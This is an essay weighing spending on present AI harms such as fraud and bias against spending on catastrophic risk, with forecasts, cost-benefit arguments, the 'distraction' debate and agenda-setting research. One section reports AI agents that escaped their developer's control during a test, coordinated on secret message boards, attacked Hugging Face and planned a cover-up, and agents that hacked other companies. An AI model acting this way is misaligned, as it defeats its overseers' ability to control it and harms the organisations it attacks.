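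The figure of 1,000 lives needs scrutiny too, because most present harms from AI are not deaths. American agencies convert between lives and money using the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or how much extra pay they demand for small increases. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. At that rate, a $100 million program that prevented $500 million of fraud would do as much good as saving about 42 lives, and a program against extinction could match it by reducing the probability of extinction by only about 1 in 190 million. This conversion leaves out the unfairness of discrimination, which is a large part of why people object to it.

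Some comparisons are less favorable to spending on catastrophic risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria, a figure the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. At that price, $100 million would save 20,000 people. A foundation that is free to fund anything has to consider this alternative, though a legislature writing an AI bill does not.

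### Estimates of the probability

The forecasting tournament is still the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction. Participants also considered a milder catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The *superforecasters*, forecasting specialists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2.13 percent, while AI experts put it at 12 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

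The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller exercise in 2023, which brought together people chosen because they disagreed. The group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. This gap matters less to the formula than you might expect, because the required reduction in risk is small under either estimate. If all of these catastrophes were extinctions, $100 million would have to remove 0.01 percent of the skeptics' risk to save 1,000 lives in expectation, or 0.00006 percent of the concerned group's.

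The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, from a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The survey asked again about AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity, but this time under different assumptions about progress. The median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 5 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which already seems a poor description of agents that can finish a day's software work on their own. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

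Rapid progress would also make present harms worse. The same experts expect the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. So it would be unfair to compare catastrophic risk under rapid progress with fraud losses at today's level.

The broadest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers expert ratings of AI risks and doesn't compare the two kinds of spending. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible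 to catastrophic.

On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. This category covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21 percent, followed by the centralization of power at 18 percent. The average estimate was 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

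These estimates are for catastrophe, not extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. At $11.8 million per life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 8,500 deaths, roughly a millionth of the number in an extinction. Multiplying 21.5 percent by 8.2 billion people would therefore give far too many expected deaths. The last row of the table assumes that the catastrophe kills exactly a million people, the threshold for deaths. A program would then have to remove 0.47 percent of the risk to save 1,000 lives, nearly 40 times the share it would need to remove from a 0.1 percent risk of extinction.

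The estimates may also be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about its risks, and the participants rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn against concluding from the 24 ratings that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

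The results also do not fully match the division between the two sides of the dispute. False information was among the five most severe risks, and inequality and unemployment had an 11 percent chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. People who put present harms first could cite these results as evidence that harms they already work on might become catastrophes.

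### How much difference money can make

None of these surveys gives the most important number in the formula, which is how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent. That 9.5-point drop can't be used as the missing number, because the experts didn't estimate what the efforts would cost and each of them may have imagined a different set of policies. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask how tractable each risk is, meaning how much effort it takes to reduce.

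Shulman and Thornley attempt a full calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill about five in nine Americans, so the package would save around 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because governments give less weight to later benefits, they then discount this by 7 percent a year for a decade, which leaves $646 billion. This exceeds the cost even without counting lives saved abroad. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans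 who are already alive, and that amount alone is also more than the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds consistent with what we know, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but no measurement supports the figure. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their own test. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation is little help in judging AI spending on its own.

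Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't mean that a program beats the alternatives. Dividing $400 billion by 181,500 American lives gives a cost of about $2.2 million per life, much worse than the $100,000 in the example above. If you count everyone in the world, the package saves at least 5 million lives at up to $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would lower the cost to about $16,000 per life. The package could therefore look worse than work on present harms, about as good, or several times better, depending on whose lives count and on a guess about how much it would reduce the risk.

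*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the superforecasters' estimates from the tournament. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percent of its initial level by 2050 would be worth about $8.4 billion to the American government. A program costing $100 million would therefore pay for itself if it removed about 0.012 percent of that risk. The calculation does not show whether any program could achieve such a reduction.

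A commenter on that post recalled a guess that $100 million could cut existential risk by about 0.01 percent. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the money would save 820,000 lives in expectation. If it means 0.01 percent of a 0.1 percent risk, the money would save 820. The commenter had also never seen a calculation that justified an actual grant for reducing existential risk, which is a fair complaint that advocates of more such funding should take seriously.

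Spending can also backfire. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which some people who worry about extinction oppose because somebody might use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth. Similarly, research that makes AI models more reliable might help companies build dangerous ones sooner. Suppose a $100 million program has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 164 lives, compared with 8,200 if it were certain to help. Programs against present harms can backfire too, but investigators have a better chance of noticing and correcting the mistake.

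### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some people accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Their objection is usually called *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely you think the stranger is to pay, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. They argue that a method that gives this advice must be flawed.

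Price answers this objection by saying that an AI disaster is not so improbable. That answer is incomplete, because the chance that a particular $100 million prevents the disaster may still be only 1 in 8 million. A donor could reasonably prefer to save 1,000 people for certain.

One problem with ignoring small probabilities is that funding decisions then depend on how the spending is divided. Suppose a government disregards any chance below one in a million. It will reject a project that cuts the risk by 1 in 8.2 million, and it will reject 999 others like it. But if the effects add up, a single program made up of all 1,000 projects would cut the risk by 1 in 8,200, and the government would have to consider it. We don't usually reject spending because it is divided into small parts. We fund aircraft inspections, for example, even though each one is very unlikely to prevent a crash.

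Risk aversion doesn't clearly favor either side. Someone who wants to be sure of achieving something will choose to save the 1,000 lives, while someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome will spend extra to prevent extinction. Aversion to unknown odds gives more support to the present-harms-first view, because the effects of a fraud program are much easier to estimate than those of work to prevent extinction.

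Price supports his view of the burden of proof with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal, whereas courts would rather let some guilty people go than convict the innocent. Price thinks AI risk is like the emergency room case. He criticizes the journal *Nature* for a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, because he thinks the journal couldn't have had the expertise to rule one out.

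This is a good reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, but it doesn't determine how much to spend after that. A hospital that finds a disease it can't treat doesn't spend its whole budget on it. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and he wants the same community to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

### Future generations

So far the calculation has counted only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. By that reckoning, the program in the example could match saving 1,000 lives by lowering the risk by 1 in 10 trillion. Almost anything that might reduce the risk slightly would outrank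 all work on present harms.

Many people reject the premise that failing to create happy people is a loss on the same scale as killing them. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument leads to unacceptable policies. A government that followed it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would remove that government from office. They recommend that even people who accept the premise ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

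Thorstad's objection is more surprising because he grants that future people count fully. Suppose every century of human life has value *v* and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. A program that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*, so the program is worth *f* × *v*. The risk *r* cancels because a higher risk gives the program more to prevent but also makes extinction in later centuries more likely. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth only one more century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

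For a cut in extinction risk of a given absolute size, such as 1 in 8 million, counting future centuries multiplies the benefit by 1/*r*, where *r* is the total risk per century. That factor is 1,000 if the total risk is 0.1 percent, but only 5 if it is 20 percent. The appeal to future generations is therefore much stronger for people who think extinction is unlikely than for those who think it is close.

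Thorstad recalculates a well-known biosecurity estimate, which assumed that a $250 billion program would reduce the danger of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with around $100 for the best global health programs. With a total risk of 1 percent, the cost hardly changed.

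Defenders of spending on catastrophic risk usually argue that we live in a *time of perils*, when risk is high but will drop sharply if we survive. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterward, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a sharp drop in risk. However, he sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that advanced AI itself would cause the drop, for instance by managing other dangers.

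His critique seriously weakens claims that reducing existential risk is millions of times better than anything else. It does not affect the original example, because that example did not count future people.

### Diminishing returns

A large budget usually shouldn't all go to whichever program scores higher on the formula, because spending has *diminishing returns*. As a field grows, an extra dollar tends to achieve less. The first investigators a fraud agency hires take the biggest cases, and later hires work on smaller ones. Similarly, the first grants for research on controlling AI can go to the most promising projects and the best-qualified people.

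Suppose the first $100 million spent on present harms saves 4,000 lives, and each further $100 million saves half as many as the one before. Suppose the first $100 million spent on preventing catastrophe saves 3,000 lives in expectation, with returns halving in the same way. With $400 million, spending everything on present harms saves 7,500 lives, and spending everything on preventing catastrophe saves 5,625 in expectation. Splitting the money equally saves 10,500 in expectation. In general, money should move toward the field where the next dollar does more good, until it would do about as much good in either.

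The best mix may still be very uneven. If the first $100 million spent on preventing catastrophe saved 400,000 lives in expectation, the government would have to spend $700 million on it before reducing present harms became the better use of the next $100 million. Returns can also increase for a while as spending grows. A laboratory for testing frontier models may be useless until it has enough computers and staff, so giving it half the money it needs could be worse than giving it nothing.

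Shulman and Thornley argue that, because of diminishing returns, a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future. They think a government would fund the cheap and effective measures first, and that the enormous extra sums spent for the sake of the far future would add little safety.

The case for splitting money between the two fields is weaker for a small donor. Someone with $10,000 to give will hardly affect the returns in either field, so they can sensibly give it all to the one with the better unfunded projects. Which field that is depends partly on how much everyone else is already spending on each.

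## The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

If warnings of extinction draw lawmakers' and donors' attention away from fraud and discrimination, anyone who funds those warnings should count that loss. Expected-value comparisons usually leave it out because they treat spending on catastrophic risk and spending on present harms as separate. Many critics are certain that the loss is real, though hardly any have tried to measure it.

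### What the critics say

*Nature* made the claim in a June 2023 editorial, soon after the extinction statement. The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that such narratives encourage countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied with Price's argument about the harm of dismissing a real danger. But even if the editors were wrong about priorities, they could still be right that the warnings distract people.

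In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender call the danger of extinction imaginary. The real harms they list are wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that misdirects regulators. Part of their case is that chatbots can't reason and are like enormous Magic 8 Balls. That is hard to believe now that AI systems solve famous problems in mathematics, but a machine can be very capable without threatening humanity.

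Timnit Gebru, who founded Hanna's institute, argued in June 2023 that talk of existential risk was a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to warning about it. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture".

Marcus blames the people who warn of extinction more than the companies. He thinks a decade of such warnings has, on net, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school with a milder complaint. Mollick thinks we should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that if everyone panics about being killed, nobody will discuss anything else. He wants policies that encourage companies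 to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about what AI could do for schools and health care.

These critics disagree about the danger. Hanna and Bender think it is unreal, Gebru calls it overblown, and Marcus rules out extinction by 2030 but expects superintelligence eventually. Mollick thinks the risk is real but gets too much attention. Any time a legislature spends on an imaginary danger is wasted, but a real danger justifies some attention. A critic who accepts that the risk is real therefore needs to explain how much attention would be too much, and Mollick doesn't suggest an amount.

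### How the distraction might work

Swoboda and colleagues turn the claim into a formal argument.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
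3. Therefore talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. An effect supports the conclusion only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Seymour, in Jacobin, argue that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI to investors, because a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. If they are right, companies should attract more money after prominent warnings than they otherwise would have. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time, but he gives no figures that would separate the effect of the warnings from enthusiasm about the products. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold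 in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the money and the warnings. In September 2026, AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, which is only weak evidence against the claim because share prices are a poor guide to what private investors did.

Even if the warnings bring in money, that isn't quite the same as distracting people from present harms, because richer companies might do more damage while reporters and regulators watched them as closely as before. Marcus's complaint about wealth and power is mostly about this enrichment, so it could be correct even if nobody had lost interest in bias.

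Companies may also talk about distant dangers to avoid answering for present ones. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. If this is a tactic, we would expect executives to bring up extinction most often when asked about present harms, and investigations to lose momentum afterward. The timing in September is weak evidence, because a researcher's resignation set off the episode. A month later, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so the warnings did not protect the company from being sued, but nobody knows whether more states would have sued without them.

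Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies could distract people from present harms by speaking only of abstract future systems and playing down current problems. But they find little evidence that companies consistently do so. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, for instance, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which they take as a sign that the company would rather suppress talk of danger than exploit it. This is one of their weaker points, since a company can silence employees about specific failures and still talk freely about distant ones.

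The complaint about executives is about who counts as an expert. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate and that journalists have few resources for challenging technologists. He describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton called a chance of extinction above 10 percent "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only respond with amazement. If talk of catastrophe caused this problem, people from the industry would dominate stories about extinction much more than stories about bias or jobs. But Mollick told Axios he was shocked at how rarely the views of workers and managers appear in the discussion of AI, which he described as "all tech people talk". His remark suggests that the industry dominates other AI stories too. Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence to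 their existing power, noting that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by minimizing the risks.

If talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from present harms, bills on those harms should become rarer, or fail more often, when lawmakers take up catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues dispute this with examples from 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. These examples are out of date, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a frontier-risk law that September. A proper test would count bills over several years.

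Their reconstruction leaves out another mechanism, in which money and talented people move from work on present harms to work on catastrophic risk. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, or more. That fundraising crowded out work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have paid for it, and some of them might have bought malaria bed nets instead. Better evidence would be a foundation that cut its grants for work on discrimination to fund research on superintelligence, or a generation of graduate students who switched topics.

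### The verdict and the evidence behind it

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". They also deny that the four effects would necessarily distract anyone, because attention isn't always zero-sum. Someone who starts thinking about how AI could end the world may notice many smaller dangers too. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, had argued in 2023 that solving current problems could also help prevent extinction.

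They concede that there could be some distraction and that some trade-offs may be unavoidable. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, might reduce present harms but do nothing about existential risk. A team with a month to spare would have to choose between that and work on existential risk.

Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has an interest in this conclusion. But readers can check the reasoning, and its main weakness has little to do with the affiliation. The paper relies heavily on examples of politicians and companies that paid attention to present harms. These examples refute the idea that talk of catastrophe has pushed everything else off the agenda, but they can't rule out that it has drawn some attention away from present harms.

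Much of the paper's other evidence comes from Grunewald, who works on AI governance and checked the claim in late 2023 using five kinds of evidence. On policy, Grunewald pointed to Biden's order and several bills in Congress on present harms. The Bletchley summit fitted the distraction claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. But Grunewald thought it natural for an international meeting to focus on global dangers.

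Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. Grunewald tried to estimate how much of the change was due to interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright moderately and searches for "AI ethics" slightly, and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

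On Twitter, prominent critics of present harms gained followers faster during and after that spring. Their organizations also kept raising money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute, and in November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing, but it was of little help because few environmentalists care only about current damage.

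Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim. That seems fair for 2023, but the check covered only a few months, and foundations often take longer to change their priorities. People may also have looked up the critics because reporters kept asking those critics to respond to the extinction warnings. If so, the critics' fame did not necessarily bring more attention to bias.

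More fundamentally, attention to present harms can grow and still be crowded out. Suppose newspapers published 1,000 stories about algorithmic bias one year and 1,200 the next, while stories about extinction multiplied. If they would have published 1,500 stories about bias without the extinction scare, it crowded out 300 of them. Grunewald tried to account for this with a statistical model, but the model assumed that no hidden factor affected both kinds of interest. A single news event, such as a congressional hearing on AI, could easily have affected both.

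Grunewald, who was closer to the people worried about extinction, came to think the question of distraction unimportant, because two sides that agreed on how large each risk was would have little reason to argue about it. That is too optimistic, since people who agree on the risks can still disagree about whether a particular speech or summit helps. But disagreement about the size of the risks may explain why the distraction argument has changed so few minds.

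### Why motive is a separate question

A company that sells smoke alarms may profit from advertising how many people die in house fires, but the warning is still true. Similarly, an AI company might attract investors by describing a real danger. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) again raises the suspicion of regulatory capture. That suspicion is a good reason to examine the rules companies propose, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

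The distraction claim doesn't depend on bad motives, since an honest warning could take up a legislature's time just as easily as a cynical one. Several critics no longer rely on accusations of cynicism. Marcus believes that many insiders are sincerely afraid, and Ball thinks that the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth. Lennard considers speculating about what the executives believe a waste of time, since the talk is convenient for them either way.

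If the only evidence of a danger is an insider's opinion, it is reasonable to ask what the insider stands to gain. The insider's motive matters much less when outside investigators can examine records of what an AI system did.

People who dismiss the warnings can have interests of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the idea that fear of AI is a paid influence campaign, because they want to avoid regulation. He acknowledges that groups that warn about AI are well funded too. Since both sides have financial backing, looking at who funds them does little to settle the question.

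### Replies in autumn 2026

By September 2026, people who took the warnings seriously could point to real incidents. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes what investigators reported in August about the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part after escaping the company's control during a test. They had planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Futrelle doesn't think the agents showed superhuman intelligence, but he found them well coordinated and very persistent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an informed impression rather than a finding, because nobody knows how to measure that distance.

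These events have changed what critics mean by real harms. Hanna and Bender's list included nothing like a swarm of rogue agents. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, denies that AI will exterminate humanity and accuses the industry of "doom marketing". Yet he also says AI companies have already let their systems hack other companies and supplied the government with "autonomously generated kill lists". Lennard, too, counts AI weapons among the harms that talk of the apocalypse leads people to ignore.

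A grant to study how groups of AI agents might evade their developers could have seemed far-fetched in 2023, but today it would fund research on a present harm. Critics who call talk of catastrophe a distraction therefore need to specify which warnings they mean. Their claim is still plausible for speculation about superintelligence, but it no longer makes much sense for warnings about rogue agents or autonomous weapons.

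Merchant would answer that people built and directed these systems, so the companies are the real danger. "Directed" seems the wrong word for agents that had escaped OpenAI's control, but he is right that the company was responsible for running them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues both that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it causes extinction, and that ruthless private companies shouldn't have such power over the future.

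Merchant also suggests that the extinction scare may strengthen the movement against the AI industry instead of distracting people from present harms. He thinks the scare spread further in 2026 than in 2023 partly because the public had learned more about the companies' conduct, the harm AI was already doing and the physical effects of data centers. This is a guess by someone who supports the movement, but it conflicts with Mollick's account in a way that researchers could test. If Merchant is right, people who hear that AI could kill everyone should become more willing to support limits on surveillance and data centers, whereas Mollick would expect them to lose interest in those issues.

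## What agenda-setting research says about competing issues

Merchant and Mollick disagree about a question that researchers in politics and communication have studied since the early 1970s. *Agenda-setting* is the process by which the public, the press or lawmakers come to treat some problems, and not others, as urgent. Much of the research examines whether a new issue takes attention away from older ones. Very little of it concerns AI, so applying it here takes some guesswork, but it suggests where distraction is more and less likely.

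### Theories of how issues rise and fall

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages, which he called the *issue-attention cycle*. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are wildly optimistic about solving the problem. They gradually discover how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They get discouraged or bored, and interest declines. After that the problem attracts only occasional bursts of attention, though still more than it did before the cycle began.

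Downs thought that by the time interest in one issue fades, another is usually on the rise and draws more public attention because it is newer. A second AI problem could therefore hasten the decline of the first. He considered problems most likely to fade if they hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting. Discrimination by hiring software fits this description fairly well, but extinction doesn't, since it would hurt everyone and is a dramatic subject. In this theory, though, interest can also fade without a competing issue. If newspapers lose interest in algorithmic bias, boredom may be as good an explanation as talk of extinction.

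Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of the theory with 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves. It was also higher after a peak than before it, by 66 percent on average in the policy areas where they could make the comparison. In welfare, for example, they counted 35 changes in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s, but no more than 11 in any earlier decade. The 1970s count is slightly inflated because it runs until mid-1982. Still, an office that a government sets up during a scare about AI may well remain after public concern fades.

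The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). Problems compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures, and each arena has a limited *carrying capacity*. A newspaper has only so many columns, and a committee only so many hours. Individuals also have limits, and may have little "surplus compassion" for other people's problems after dealing with their own. But attention can also spread between arenas. A television report can lead to a hearing, which leads to more reports, so attention to a problem can grow quickly until it reaches these limits.

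If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, a second AI problem has to take attention from some other issue, but not necessarily from the first AI problem. An editor who wants to run a story on rogue agents could drop one about biased software or one about cryptocurrency.

The political scientist John Kingdon put more weight on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow mostly independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a brief "policy window". Kingdon also observed that a window for one subject often helps open one for a similar subject. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, and trucking two years later. Alarm about rogue AI agents might therefore help a senator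 who already has a bill on discrimination in hiring, but a colleague with a bill on bioweapons could also use the window instead.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy can stay much the same for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*. Their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) starts from the fact that lawmakers can't consider every issue at once, so they leave most to small groups of specialists. When attention shifts, outsiders get involved and may redefine the issue. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner argue that governments have plenty of information and that the hard part is deciding which problems to attend to.

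Under this theory, a second AI problem might have no visible effect for years and then change what lawmakers think AI policy is about, so there is little reason to expect each new hearing on catastrophe to mean one fewer on bias. If lawmakers came to see AI mainly as a national security issue, committees on defense and intelligence might take over from those that handle employment and civil rights. People who work on discrimination could then lose influence even while Congress paid more attention to AI than ever.

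### Tests of zero-sum attention

Attention is *zero-sum* when the total is fixed, so one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) argued that this is the general rule. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important problems on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

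Zhu proposed a model in which news about an issue wins over people who were concerned about something else. Simplified, it is:

change in concern about A = *b* × (news about A × concern about other issues) − *c* × (news about other issues × concern about A)

The first product represents people who turn to A because of news about it, and the second represents people who turn away from A because of other news. The numbers *b* and *c* measure how strong the two effects are.

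The test covered the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. Coders counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news. Sixteen national polls gave the percentage of people who named each issue as the most important problem facing the country.

News about the deficit drew public attention away from the war around the time of the government shutdown in October 1990. News about the war drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American forces built up in the Gulf. But news about either issue made more people worry about the recession. Zhu thinks this was because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy.

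Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but the two in which recession news drew people away from the other issues were not statistically significant. The data are also somewhat biased toward the theory. When a poll asks for the single most important problem, anyone who switches to the war has to drop another issue, even if they are still as worried about it. There were also far fewer polls than weeks, so Zhu filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls.

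War and the deficit are also less alike than two dangers of AI. A study Zhu mentions seems a closer comparison. It found that news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

Maxwell McCombs and Zhu later studied answers to the "most important problem" question from 1954 to 1994. They found that the public agenda's capacity remained limited even as Americans became better educated, but concern spread across a wider range of issues, and issues came and went faster. An issue that drops off the agenda may therefore have been displaced by many others at once, which makes it hard to attribute its decline to any one of them.

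### Climate change and the pandemic

Psychologists have a similar hypothesis about emotion, called the *finite pool of worry*. They propose that people can worry only so much, so greater worry about one threat reduces worry about others. COVID-19 was an unusually good chance to test this, because a frightening new problem arrived almost everywhere at once while climate change remained as serious as before.

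*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth measure, the perceived threat to respondents and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of fairly strict lockdown, 55 percent still considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent chose COVID-19.

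The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" in Evensen and colleagues' sample fell from 0.145 percent before March 2020 to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. People were apparently talking about climate change much less, though they took it about as seriously as before.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, shows that worry about the economy rose markedly with the number of COVID-19 cases. The pandemic increased concern about the economy, just as the Gulf conflict had increased concern about the recession,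 presumably because people could see how one problem would make the other worse.

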